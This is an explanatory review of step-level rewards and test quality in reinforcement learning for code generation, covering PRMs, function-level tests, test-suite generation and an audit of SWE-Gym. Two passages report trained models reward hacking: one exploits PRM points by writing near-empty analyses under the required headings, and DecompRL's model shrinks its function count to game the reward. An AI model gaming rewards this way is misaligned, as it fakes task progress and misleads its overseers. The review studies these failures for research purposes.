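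The line labels may not account for all of the gain from the value model. The PRM started as the value model of the earlier training run, so the new run also kept some of that training. A run that started from the old value model without the line labels would separate the two effects.

Dai and colleagues also found that the PRM helped on answers longer than about 100 tokens but made no difference or did slight harm on shorter ones. This fits the method's purpose, since a single reward for the whole program gives less information about each line when the program is long.

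The choice of the PRM's training data mattered more than the amount. Doubao scored highest on LiveCodeBench, 29.8, with a PRM trained only on failed programs that had at least one correct prefix. Training the PRM on all the data gave 26.9, and two other selections gave 26.9 and 27.8. All three scores are below the 28.2 that Doubao reached without a PRM, so a PRM trained on poorly chosen examples can lower performance.

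### Changing one part of a correct program

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, start from correct programs instead of failed ones. A teacher model rewrites one line or block at a time, either to change what it does or to express the same thing differently, and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. They then run the tests and label the rewritten part "chosen" if the program passes and "rejected" if it fails. Because only that part has changed, it must be the cause of any failure.

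This method, PRLCoder, needs good tests. The test "abc" would catch the removal of "+ 1" from a correct palindrome program, but if the suite contained only the other four words, the faulty line would pass and count as correct. In the first version of the work, Ye and colleagues encountered this problem on MBPP, which has three tests per problem, and had a language model write more tests. That version slightly improved a model with 770 million parameters, raising pass@1 on the extended MBPP test set from 18.0% to 18.7% and pass@80 from 60.3% to 63.8%.

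The final version used DeepSeek-Coder and APPS+, as EGCA did later. The table shows pass@1 on the APPS+ test problems.

| Training | APPS+ |
|---|---|
| None | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.0 |
| RLTF | 32.4 |
| StepCoder | 36.1 |
| PRLCoder, PPO with line scores | 35.2 |
| PRLCoder, DPO with lines | 36.7 |
| PRLCoder, DPO with blocks | 38.8 |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer the chosen version of a line or block to the rejected one. It needs no reward model, and the model doesn't have to generate new programs during training. The PRM classified about 75% of examples correctly but led to a lower score than StepCoder's simple masking. Ye and colleagues think that unimportant lines confused the PRM and that long prefixes made later lines hard to judge. The advantage of their best version therefore comes from comparing edits to correct programs, and the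 result provides little support for learned line scores.

They took StepCoder's result from its original paper, so small differences from it may reflect the setup. The comparison in the EGCA paper has a similar weakness. Kumar and colleagues describe all methods as trained under the same conditions, but their HumanEval and MBPP scores for supervised fine-tuning, RLTF and StepCoder match those of Ye and colleagues to the decimal. The scores match even though Kumar and colleagues' untrained model scored higher. EGCA's lead over GRPO is probably more reliable than its lead over StepCoder.

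### Scoring the plan as well as the code

Many models write a plan before they write a program, and the plan may contain the real mistake. In *CodePRM*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM to score the steps of such plans. They had a model explore many plans and write programs from them. Each step's label is the average pass rate of the programs that came from it. If a step leads to three programs that pass 100%, 90% and 80% of their tests, its label is 0.9.

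CodePRM scores a step using the problem, the plan, the program and the results of running that program on the public tests. It uses the program and test results because scoring from the problem and plan alone, as PRMs for mathematics do, worked no better in the CodePRM experiments than choosing at random among the finished programs. CodePRM can therefore judge a plan only after a program exists, which makes it more like a debugger than a guide to writing code.

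The experiments used CodePRM to improve the answers of finished models, not to train them. When CodePRM chose among 16 attempts by GPT-4o-mini, the chosen programs solved 54% of introductory APPS problems, 52% of interview problems and 23% of competition problems. With Skywork-PRM-7B, a general PRM that was not given the test results, the figures were 38%, 35% and 17%. Some of this advantage may come simply from having the public test results, so a useful comparison would be to choose any program that passed those tests.

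The other use of CodePRM depends more on finding the faulty step. If a program fails a public test, CodePRM scores the steps of its plan, and the generating model rewrites those that score 0.5 or less. Combined with a tree search, this solved 62%, 57% and 29% of the three kinds of problems. An earlier search that also revised its plans but didn't use CodePRM solved 59%, 49% and 28%. Each figure is based on 100 problems, so only the eight-point gain on interview problems is large enough to stand out.

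Li, Dai and colleagues also trained a version with labels of 0 and 1 instead of average pass rates. Training on average pass rates led to programs that passed more tests than those from the 0 and 1 version, but about the same share of programs passed every test. Other researchers saw a similar result when they used the pass rate directly as a reward.

### What makes a prefix correct

The methods can disagree about the same line. Here is how they would treat line 4 of program C, the one with the missing "+ 1":

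| Method | Treatment of line 4 | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| StepCoder | Same update as the other lines, because the tests ran all of them | A record of the lines that ran |
| EGCA | The whole advantage | A reference solution, records of both runs and a helper model |
| Dai and colleagues | +1 if any continuation works around it, otherwise −1 | Tests and up to 20 completed programs per check |
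| PRLCoder | "Rejected", because the other lines stay the same | A reference solution, a teacher model and good tests |

A continuation can work around line 4. If the model keeps the short loop but changes line 5 to `t = word[i:j+1]` and measures the length as `j - i + 1`, the program is correct. The mistake is a mismatch between the loop and the lines inside it, so changing either one can fix it.

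Suppose one of the 20 continuations finds this solution. Binary search then accepts lines 1 to 4 and moves to the second half of the program. If no continuation after line 5 produces a correct program, lines 5 to 8 all get −1, even though they match the reference exactly. EGCA would penalize line 4 instead, which is also reasonable but teaches the model something different.

A label of +1 therefore depends on the model as well as on the line. A stronger model would recover from more mistakes, so more bad lines would be labeled +1.

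A correct prefix can also be labeled as faulty. If a prefix contains no mistakes, but the rest of the problem is so hard that the model completes it correctly only 5% of the time, the chance that all 20 attempts fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. At a success rate of 1%, it is 82%. When all 20 fail, the prefix gets −1 because the model is too weak to finish the solution. This may be one reason Dai and colleagues got better results after removing problems on which every attempt failed and no correct prefix was found.

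One example shows how a PRM can correct such labeling errors. The program had to find the shortest password that does not appear in any of a list of dangerous ones. Binary search gave −1 to the line that begins the main function, `def generate_strong_password():`, which is correct. The trained PRM gave this line +0.87 and the next one, which sets the first password to try, +0.93. Its scores became negative only at the line that begins the flawed search. The PRM had seen many similar function headers in programs that worked, so it could be more accurate than the label for this one, but it can't correct a mistake that occurs throughout its training data.

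Another solution is to measure whether a step lowers the chance of success. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, do this for a related task. Their model reads a problem and a faulty program and has to write a test that exposes the fault. It first analyzes the program, then designs an input and predicts the correct output. After each step, they sample eight continuations and compute

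progress = success rate after the step / success rate before the step

A step counts as good if this ratio is at least 0.9. If six of eight continuations succeeded before a step and three of eight after it, the ratio is 0.5 and the step counts as bad. The rule of Dai and colleagues would count the same step as correct, because success is still possible.

Gan and colleagues compared several limits by using the resulting PRMs to guide the search of an untrained model. With a limit of 0.1, the model wrote a successful test for 11.44% of the faulty programs, hardly more than the 10.98% it achieved without a PRM. With a limit of 0.9, it reached 15.10%. Since one success in eight continuations is enough to reach a ratio of 0.1, the lower limit only checks whether success is still possible, apart from a separate rule for first steps and for steps that follow a success rate of 0. On this task, at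 least, it works better to check whether a step lowered the success rate.

Sampling only eight continuations gives noisy rates, so Gan and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3.2 label every step. They kept an answer only if the two sets of labels agreed on all its steps, which left 23,100 of 55,200 answers. People then checked 450 of the labels in a separate set and changed 46 (about 10%). The PRM matched the corrected labels 77% of the time.

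### Rewarding good steps only after success

An unreliable PRM becomes a bigger problem when a model trains on its scores. In Gan and colleagues' task, a test earns one point if its input exposes the fault and another if its output is correct. For program C, "abc" with the output 3 earns both points, while "abc" with the output 2 earns only the first. "level" with the output 4 earns only the second, because program C handles that word correctly and the input therefore doesn't expose the fault. The PRM can add up to one more point for each step.

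They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with different conditions for paying these extra points. The table shows how often its tests earned both of the main points.

| When the model receives PRM points | Successful tests |
|---|---|
| Never (GRPO) | 25.17% |
| Always | 23.34% |
| If the input exposes the fault or the output is correct | 24.03% |
| Only if both are true | 27.69% |

When the PRM points were always available, the model learned to exploit them. In one example, it kept the required headings but wrote only "Logical flaw" as its analysis and left the other sections empty. The PRM was trained on real reasoning and did not score such empty answers reliably.

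The strictest condition succeeded on 11 more of the 437 faulty programs in the evaluation than GRPO did. A simpler version gave all steps of an answer the same advantage, based on the lowest of their scores. It reached 26.77%, so scoring the steps separately added only about four programs.

Dai and colleagues chose nearly the opposite condition. They weighted line scores ten times as heavily in programs that failed, because the tests provide no guidance for those programs. The size of the extra reward may explain why both approaches worked. In Dai and colleagues' formula, a program that fails can never outscore one that passes. When Gan and colleagues always awarded the PRM points, an answer that achieved one of its two goals could score as high as one that achieved both but had poor step scores.

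Rewarding only successful answers also means that the PRM no longer helps find the mistake in a failed one, though it can still separate good steps from lucky ones in a successful one. Gan and colleagues therefore treat one kind of failure separately. When an input exposes the fault but the predicted output is wrong, they run a reference solution to get the correct output. They show this output to a copy of the model and train the original to imitate the copy's predictions. Adding this training to GRPO without any step scores raised the success rate to 28.38%, slightly higher than with the PRM. Combining the two raised it to 28.83%.

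## Separate tests for each step of a solution

A faulty part is easier to find in a program made of several functions, because a computer can test each function separately. A failed test then points to one function, so running the code directly provides feedback on individual steps. A passed test still shows only that the function is correct on the tested inputs.

### One mistake in three functions

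Here is program C from the palindrome example, rewritten as three functions:

```
def is_palindrome(t):
    return t == t[::-1]

def stretches(s):
    n = len(s)
    return [s[i:j] for i in range(n) for j in range(i + 1, n)]

def longest(s):
    return max((len(t) for t in stretches(s) if not is_palindrome(t)), default=0)
```

The mistake is in `stretches`, where the last range should end at `n + 1`. As before, the program passes four of the five tests and fails "abc". Now suppose each function has its own test. `is_palindrome("abba")` correctly returns True. `stretches("ab")` should return "a", "ab" and "b", but it returns only "a". `longest("abc")` should return 3, and its result depends on which version of `stretches` it calls.

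| Function | Label from the whole program | Own test, with correct versions of the other functions | Own test, inside program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| `is_palindrome` | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| `stretches` | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| `longest` | Fail | Pass | Fail |

A reward for the whole program encourages or discourages all three functions together. Only the tests for individual functions distinguish between them, and `longest` is labeled correctly only if its test runs with a correct `stretches`.

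### How STEP-KTODER labels functions

Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, test each function alongside correct versions of the others. Their method, STEP-KTODER, prepares the training data in four stages:

1. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger model, rewrites a problem's reference solution as several functions. The researchers keep the rewrite only if it passes the problem's original tests.
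2. The same model proposes four to six small inputs for each function, including edge cases such as an empty list. It does not write the expected outputs, which come from running the reference function.
3. The model in training receives a skeleton of the program, with the name, inputs and description of each function but no code inside. It fills in the skeleton eight times.
4. Each new function replaces its counterpart in the reference program and runs on its tests. The complete new program also runs on the original tests.

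About 83% of the testable functions have at least one valid test, and the rest get no label. For each problem, the researchers keep at most one passing and one failing program. They prefer failing programs that contain both good and bad functions, because these show where the mistake is.

The training itself extends Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO). DPO, which PRLCoder used, needs pairs of better and worse answers, while KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each program. It compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training:

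r = log(π(program) / π_frozen(program))

loss = 1 − σ(β(r − z)) for a good program

loss = 1 − σ(β(z − r)) for a bad program

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, β is 0.1, and z estimates how far the model has moved from the frozen copy overall. Reducing the loss makes good programs more likely and bad ones less likely. STEP-KTODER calculates the same kind of loss for each function from that function's tokens alone, and adds the results to the loss for the program:

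total loss = program loss + (sum of the function losses) / number of functions

For program C, the program loss pushes down every token, while the function losses push `is_palindrome` and `longest` up and `stretches` further down. At the start of training, each function loss has a third of the weight of the program loss, so the update pushes the two correct functions down two thirds as strongly as ordinary KTO would, and `stretches` four thirds as strongly. With these weights, the method only reduces the penalty on correct functions in a failed program, although Nechnech and colleagues describe it as preserving them.

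### What the function labels add

The table shows the scores on the two hardest benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | BigCodeBench Hard: untrained | KTO | STEP-KTODER | LiveCodeBench: untrained | KTO | STEP-KTODER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 5.4 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 10.1 | 11.5 | 12.8 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 10.8 | 12.2 | 12.8 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
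| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.5 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 14.2 |

The paper reports relative gains over KTO of up to 11.5%, but the absolute gains are small. BigCodeBench Hard has 148 problems, so each model solved only one or two more than with KTO. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds, and STEP-KTODER scored higher than KTO every time. It averaged 12.8% on BigCodeBench Hard, compared with 11.3% for KTO, and 12.3% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 10.9%. On the five easier benchmarks, the averages differed by at most 0.2 points.

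They also trained this model with parts of the method changed:

| Labels | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Whole program only (KTO) | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| Functions only | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| Both | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Both, leaving out conflicts | 11.5 | 11.9 |
| Both, with function labels from GPT-5.4 mini | 9.5 | 11.2 |

A conflict is a program that passes although one of its functions fails, or that fails although all its tested functions pass. Leaving out these cases removed most of the gain. One example is a task scheduling problem in which the program must calculate the minimum number of time intervals. The model's program passed the dataset's tests but failed the function tests, because one function ignored the total number of tasks and could return too small an answer.

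*FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) also treats functions as steps, but it labels a function by sampling ways to complete the program, and it trains a process reward model (PRM) to choose among finished programs.

### SciWalker's scientific problems

Unlike STEP-KTODER, which divides existing problems into steps, *SciWalker* (2026) creates new problems that are already divided. Its format comes from SciCode, a benchmark of research problems in which each step requires a function that later steps can use.

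The construction starts with what the paper calls operators, each of which is a function from a scientific software library together with a way of using it. For example, `fsolve`, which solves equations numerically, appears in 35 operators, including one that runs it on a single case and one that checks how well the solution fits. A graph connects operators that can sensibly follow one another, and a random walk through the graph produces a chain of 3 to 15 operators.

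DeepSeek-V4-Flash then judges whether the chain could make a sensible problem, chooses a scientific setting, and writes the problem and its tests. It also writes two solutions, one using basic numerical operations and one using the specialized library functions. The system runs both on the same inputs and sends any errors back to the model for repair.

One chain of 11 operators became a problem about a chemical whose concentration falls over time. The solver must fit the curve y = A × exp(−kt) + B to measurements in five steps:

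1. Calculate the errors of the current fit and how they change with A, k and B.
2. Improve the three values once.
3. Repeat the improvement until the fit settles.
4. Measure how sensitive the result is to small errors.
5. Remove measurements that lie too far from the curve.

The first version failed its checks, and the model needed three rounds of repair to fix it. Of 66,889 chains, 8,178 led to problems that passed every check and a final quality review. They contain 37,820 steps in total.

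### A separate reward for each step

During training, the model writes eight solutions to each problem, one step at a time, and sees its own earlier code at each step. A step earns a reward of 1 if it passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. The training method, group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), compares the eight attempts at the same step to calculate advantages, as GRPO does. It differs from GRPO mainly in that it limits the size of an update using the probability of the whole response instead of the probability of each token.

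Rewards from later steps do not count toward earlier ones, unlike in the process version of GRPO.

*SciWalker* gives no reasons for these two rules and does not test alternatives. Requiring every test to pass avoids rewarding a nearly correct function that later steps would have to rely on, but it also means the model learns nothing from a step on which all eight attempts fail. Keeping the rewards separate means that a correct first step loses no credit when the fifth step fails. However, it also means there is no penalty for the problems that a very slow first step causes in later steps, as long as it passes its own tests.

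Separate rewards also don't stop earlier mistakes from affecting later steps. The eight attempts at a step can start from different earlier code. If the tests run on that code, a correct `longest` earns 0 after a faulty `stretches` and 1 after a correct one. The `longest` that earned 0 would then get a negative advantage because of a mistake in the previous step. STEP-KTODER avoids this by testing each function inside the reference program.

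Training with GSPO raised the share of SciCode steps that Qwen3.5-9B solved from 29.3% to 39.2%, or about 29 more of the 288 steps. Training with PPO raised it to 32.6%. On LiveCodeBench, the model improved from 61.9% to 74.9% with GSPO but fell to 57.6% with PPO.

These gains are much larger than those of STEP-KTODER, but they do not show that separate rewards work better than one reward for the whole problem. None of the experiments used a single reward, so the new problems alone might explain the improvement. The researchers also used SciCode scores to choose which version of the trained model to report, which makes its reported SciCode score somewhat optimistic. Part of the gain may come from the trained model finishing more of its answers. In one attempt at a SciCode step, the untrained model repeated the same four lines about importing a library 308 times and reached the length limit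 without writing any code.

### ORPS, a search through complete programs

A step can also be a complete draft of the program. *Reasoning Through Execution* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in Outcome-Refining Process Supervision (ORPS). ORPS guides a trained model during inference without training it further, and it needs no separately trained reward model.

The search keeps several drafts. In each round, the model reasons about how to improve a draft or replace its algorithm, and writes new complete programs. The computer runs them on tests and measures other properties, such as speed and complexity. The same model reads the results, criticizes each program and gives it a score. A weighted sum of this score and the measured results determines which drafts continue to the next round. The search can therefore replace a slow brute-force program with a different algorithm instead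 of only repairing it.

On LBPP, a set of 162 difficult programming problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 40.1% with a single answer, 53.1% when tests picked the best of several answers, and 59.9% with ORPS, using tests the model wrote itself to guide the search. With the dataset's tests, ORPS reached 77.8%, but these appear to be the same tests that grade the final program, so that figure is not fairly comparable to ordinary pass@1. On the easier MBPP problems, ORPS with model-written tests scored 76.7%, below both the single answer (79.0%) and the best of several (82.9%).

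Running the drafts accounts for much of ORPS's benefit on LBPP. The score fell from 59.9% to 43.8% without it, but only to 55.6% without the written reasoning. When Yu and colleagues had the model score individual lines of reasoning instead of complete programs, the score was 38.3%. ORPS still tests whole programs, so the model has to work out which part of a draft to change.

### Who divides the problem

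In both STEP-KTODER and *SciWalker*, another model chooses the steps. STEP-KTODER's instructions do not allow the model being trained to write a solution with different steps, so it is never penalized for a correct one. For example, the short solution to the palindrome problem does not use `stretches`, so a model that must fill in the skeleton above cannot practise that solution.

Requiring solutions to divide well into steps also excludes many problems. Only 43.9% of the rewritten solutions from TACO still passed their original tests, compared with 88.9% of those from APPS. The researchers had already removed problems without a suitable function format, including all those that TACO rates as hard or very hard. The training data therefore consists mostly of easier problems.

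*DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle et al., 2026) lets the model choose how to divide the problem and uses only whole-program tests. It builds on *Parsel* (2022), a system that assembles programs from separately written functions. One copy of the model describes up to six functions, and another copy writes eight versions of each. With three functions, these 24 pieces of code can be combined into 8³ = 512 programs. The method estimates a version's value by comparing the results of all tested programs with those of the programs that do not contain it.

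Dividing a problem into functions can make a model less likely to solve it. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 14.0% of LiveCodeBench problems in the normal way and 11.0% when it had to divide them. After training, it solved fewer problems than a GRPO-trained model when both could write only 5,000 tokens per problem (18% against 29%), but more when they could write 500,000 (48% against 44%). The model also learned to use fewer functions during training, which Decugis and colleagues consider a form of reward hacking. With only one function, the method would be the same as writing the whole program at once. A simple bonus for using more functions also led to reward hacking.

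### When a function test is wrong

Even with a fixed division, a test can reject a correct function. Suppose another version of `stretches` returns "a", "b" and "ab", in that order. The whole program works equally well, but the function fails a test that compares its list with the reference output, so STEP-KTODER labels it as faulty.

Some of its conflicts may be of this kind. When several of the eight programs pass, the researchers prefer one in which no function fails, so conflicts of this type mostly remain where every passing program had a failing function. Either the model repeated a hidden mistake, as it may have done in the scheduling problem, or the function test was too strict. The score was better with conflicts included, which suggests that many of them are useful, though the difference on BigCodeBench Hard was only two problems.

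*SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found many overly strict tests in SciCode, even though scientists wrote that benchmark. In one problem, the program must split a matrix into two factors, and the sign of one column is a matter of convention. The test accepts only one sign, but the problem does not specify which. Defects that reject correct answers affected 155 of 287 steps. Because a problem counts as solved only if every step passes, they affected 58 of 64 problems. After the corrections, twelve leading models solved 69% to 92% of complete problems, up from 9% to 27%. *SciWalker* used the uncorrected benchmark, so its 39.2% probably understates the trained model's ability.

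The effect of a bad test depends on the training method. In *SciWalker*, a test that rejects every attempt at a step produces no update, while a test that accepts only one of two valid conventions trains the model to prefer that one. STEP-KTODER does not compare attempts, so every wrong "fail" label lowers the probability of a correct function. The experiment with GPT-5.4 mini, which predicted test results by reading the functions and tests without running them, shows how harmful this can be. Its predictions matched the real results for 94.1% of the failing functions but only 52.2% of the passing ones. Training on these labels left the model being trained slightly worse on BigCodeBench Hard than before.

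Running the code prevents such prediction errors, but it cannot correct a misunderstanding that the solution and the tests share. In *SciWalker*, one model writes the tests and both solutions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independently written tests and solutions.

Tests can also be too weak. To check for this, Nechnech and colleagues made 27,958 small changes to the reference functions, such as reversing a comparison or altering a constant. The tests caught 92.6% of them. A model's mistakes may be harder to catch than these mechanical changes. In a problem about matching left and right shoes, the only remaining test for the main function used an empty list, and the model's program was wrong even though both of its functions passed their tests.

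### Whether correct parts make a correct program

Nechnech and colleagues also tested whether the labels identify the functions that make a program fail. They took failed programs that contained both passing and failing functions and replaced the failing ones with the reference versions. This repaired 74.9% of the programs. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions that had passed repaired only 1.2%. In the remaining quarter, the fault must lie in code that passed its function tests or had no such tests.

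Decugis and colleagues studied programs whose functions had no tests of their own. They examined 20 divisions that had each led to at least one working program, with up to four versions of each function. They counted a version as good if it appeared in any program that passed. Of the 893 programs made entirely of good versions, 859 passed. Good versions therefore usually worked together, but the sample leaves out divisions that never produced a working program.

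Correct parts can still fail together if, for example, one function counts positions from 0 and another from 1. STEP-KTODER's whole-program label covers such cases. Training on function labels alone gave lower scores than ordinary KTO on the two hardest benchmarks. *SciWalker* tests the complete solution when it creates a problem, but its training reward does not include those tests.

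## Test suites that misjudge programs

A faulty test for one function spoils the feedback on that function, but a faulty test in the suite for a whole program can spoil the reward for the entire problem. Most contest sites keep their official tests secret, so developers of training data usually have to make their own. To judge a suite, they run it on programs that they already know to be right or wrong and calculate two rates:

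true positive rate = correct programs that the suite accepts / all correct programs

true negative rate = wrong programs that the suite rejects / all wrong programs

A test suite with high true positive and true negative rates can still reward many wrong programs when the model rarely succeeds. If 100 of 1,000 rollouts are correct, a suite with a true positive rate of 0.95 and a true negative rate of 0.90 accepts 95 of the correct programs and 90 of the 900 wrong ones. Only 95 of the 185 rewarded programs (51%) are then correct. That share would be 90% if half of the rollouts were correct and 9% if only 1% were, so hard problems need stricter suites than easy ones.

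Training can still make progress with a share of 51%, because a correct program earns the reward 95% of the time and a wrong one only 10% of the time. If the errors were random, the average difference between their rewards would shrink from 1 to 0.85 (0.95 minus 0.10), and GRPO would still favor correct programs. But a suite's errors usually repeat. If no test contains a word made of one repeated letter, the suite accepts program B from the palindrome example in every rollout. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that such systematic errors can slow training down, make it level off early or make it collapse, depending on their type.

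### Making new tests

CodeContests, a collection of programming problems, got most of its tests by mutation, or making random changes to existing inputs. These changes often break the rules in the problem statement. For example, a problem may require an order for doing a set of tasks and guarantee that no tasks depend on each other in a circle. If a mutation creates such a circle, no valid order exists, and the expected output is whatever the reference program printed.

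In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked 1.18 million of these tests and found that only 67.1% followed their problem's input rules. They also ran the suites on contestants' submissions to 10,166 problems. For more than 4,000 problems, the suite accepted at most 10% of the correct programs. The causes were invalid inputs and, for many problems, a suite that accepted only one of several right answers.

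In their replacement, a language model writes a generator, a program that produces inputs of a chosen size and type. The model also writes a validator, which checks every input against the problem's rules and reports violations so that the model can correct the generator. A reference program computes the outputs, and a separate checker handles problems with several right answers. With 25 tests per problem instead of about 100, this method increased the number of problems on which both rates were at least 0.9 by over 80%. The validator can still miss a rule, and the system cannot detect this automatically.

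*rStar-Coder* (2025) produces expected outputs for problems that a language model invented, which have no reference program. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, writes 16 programs for each problem, and all 16 run on the same set of at least 50 inputs. If at least 60% of the programs (40% for problems based on difficult contest problems) return the same outputs on all the inputs, these become the expected outputs. The idea is that wrong programs tend to be wrong in different ways. About 380,000 of 1.57 million problems passed this filter.

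On 64 older problems that had reference programs, the majority output was right for 96.8% of the inputs. When GPT-4o wrote inputs and outputs directly, only 12.7% were right. If the mistakes in the majority outputs were spread evenly, only about 20% of suites with 50 tests would be free of them (0.968⁵⁰). The mistakes probably cluster in problems that most of the programs misread, so more suites would be free of them. But a suite built on a shared misreading would reject correct programs and reward programs that make the same mistake.

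*CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) improves tests by running them on submissions already known to be correct or incorrect. GPT-5 writes a test generator, then revises it for up to three rounds based on which submissions the tests misjudged.

In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) show the model faulty programs and ask it for inputs that break them. Their method, RobustTests, keeps a test only if at least one faulty program fails it, then selects tests that catch different sets of programs. The palindrome problem shows why this could help. Random seven-letter words would expose program C almost at once, but only about one in 309 million is a single repeated letter, such as "aaaaaaa", which anyone who had read program B would try immediately.

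### Better tests or just more of them

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on several versions of the tests. The table shows the two rates and the model's pass@1 on LiveCodeBench, all in percent. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 25.05.

| Test suites | Tests per problem | True positive rate | True negative rate | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 96 | 85.18 | 81.52 | 27.10 |
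| CodeContests+ | 25 | 85.68 | 86.03 | 26.52 |
| CodeContests+ | 62 | 85.05 | 88.82 | 29.17 |
| CodeContests+ | 97 | 83.84 | 89.35 | 29.61 |
| HardTests | – | 68.06 | 89.17 | 26.54 |
| CodeContests-O | 40 | 89.37 | 90.89 | 34.57 |

In the three CodeContests+ rows, suites with more tests from the same generators catch more wrong programs, but they also reject more correct ones, because each added test is another chance for a correct program to fail. If every test wrongly rejected 0.2% of correct programs, independently of the others, 25 tests would accept 95% of them and 97 tests only 82%. The real decline is much smaller, probably because the same programs fail many of the faulty tests. In training, the larger suites still did better than the smallest one.

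CodeContests-O did best, with fewer than half as many tests as the largest version of CodeContests+. Its rates are somewhat inflated because Cai and colleagues measured them on the pool of programs that had guided the revisions. But the rates were already 86.04% and 89.42% before revision, so a good part of the advantage came from GPT-5's first attempt.

Such rates depend heavily on the programs and problems used to measure them, as disagreement about HardTests shows. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), which introduced these suites, reports that its method improved recall (the true positive rate) by 11 points. It reports a similar gain in precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct (51% in the example above).

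Other training comparisons found smaller differences:

- Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with the old and new tests for the same problems. The new tests raised its LiveCodeBench score from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium problems and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. They had chosen problems on which the new suites worked well, which favors the new suites.
- The RobustTests experiments used Qwen3-32B, a binary reward and about 40 tests per problem. The model scored 65.41 with CodeContests+, 66.21 with CodeContests-O and 67.84 with RobustTests. The advantage of CodeContests-O over CodeContests+, about five points or more in the table, was less than one point here.
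- Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-CodeTest*, kept an input only if two reference programs gave the same output. Qwen3-4B scored 59.1 with their tests and 57.3 with the original ones. They selected the training problems separately for each version, so the problems may also have differed.

In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model write 200 programs for each problem and another write up to 100 tests, then chose the program that passed the most tests. Adding tests improved the choice, especially on harder problems. They also trained a small model, CodeRM-8B, to write tests. A single test from this model rejected 39% of correct programs and accepted 11% of wrong ones. With 100 tests combined, those rates were 23% and 16%.

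These tests were used to select among finished programs, not to train a model. The method also tolerates faulty tests better than the binary reward does, because it can select a correct program that fails some of them.

### One wrong test

Suppose someone enters 2 instead of 3 as the expected output for "abc" in the palindrome suite. Program C, which is missing a "+ 1", prints 2, so it now passes all five tests, while the correct program A fails one.

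| Program | Binary reward | Advantage (binary) | Pass rate | Advantage (pass rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0 | −0.58 | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| B | 0 | −0.58 | 0.6 | −0.17 |
| C | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.18 |
| D | 0 | −0.58 | 0.2 | −1.52 |

The binary reward discourages the correct program as strongly as the one that always prints 0. The pass-rate reward still encourages the correct program, though less than it encourages program C.

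If the wrong entry were 7, no program would produce it, so every binary reward would be 0 and the problem would drop out of training. Under the pass-rate reward, program A would lose only a fifth of its credit, or a hundredth in a suite of 100 tests, so the model could still learn something from the problem. But A and C would tie at 0.8, because the only test that could distinguish them is wrong. The case-level feedback also would not show which test is wrong.

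In the RobustTests experiments, Zhang and colleagues tried a form of partial credit for this reason. A program receives a reward of 1.1 if it passes every test, −0.1 if it passes none, and otherwise a tenth of its pass rate. Partial credit raised the LiveCodeBench score by 0.55 points with the full method and by 1.19 points without the validator, when more of the tests were invalid. The larger gain with more invalid tests fits the explanation, but the difference is small, and Li and colleagues found no lasting benefit from the ordinary pass-rate reward.

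The validator rejected about 30% of the generated tests, and a manual check found that about 10% of the accepted ones were still invalid, which would be about four in a suite of 40. If every invalid test rejected correct programs, almost no problem would be solvable under the binary reward. But that reward worked better with these tests than with CodeContests+, so most of the invalid ones were probably harmless, perhaps because correct programs usually give the same output even on inputs that break a rule.

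### An audit of SWE-Gym

The most detailed study of both kinds of error deals with software repair. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 training tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub. Each task gives the model a piece of software and an "issue", a message that reports a bug or requests a feature. The model writes a patch (a change to the code) and gets a binary reward from hidden tests, which come from the patch that originally resolved the issue.

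Developers of such collections usually check only that the original patch passes the tests and the unpatched software fails them. This shows that at least one patch can earn the reward, but not that every correct patch does or that wrong patches do not.

To find false negatives, Zhang and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol:

1. Both models read every assertion, a single check within a test, and judged whether it might reject a correct patch. They did not know how often anyone had solved the task.
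2. If either model flagged an assertion, each wrote an alternative patch that followed the issue but differed from the original in the disputed detail.
3. The computer ran the tests on the alternatives. The task counted as faulty only if the tests rejected a patch that its writer considered a reasonable reading of the issue.
4. In 374 tasks, mostly because their ratings differed or were unsure, the models reviewed each other's patches and debated them. This cleared 171 tasks.

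Of the 2,001 tasks that reached this stage, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected correct patches. In about half of these tasks, the test checked for behavior that the issue did not ask for. Others required exact wording, function names or design choices that nobody could infer from the issue. In one task, the issue asked for an error when a user tries to remove a permission that does not exist. The hidden test also required the message "No policy is associated with the given resource." The model failed this task in all eight attempts, but succeeded in seven out of eight after the researchers added the wording to the task description.

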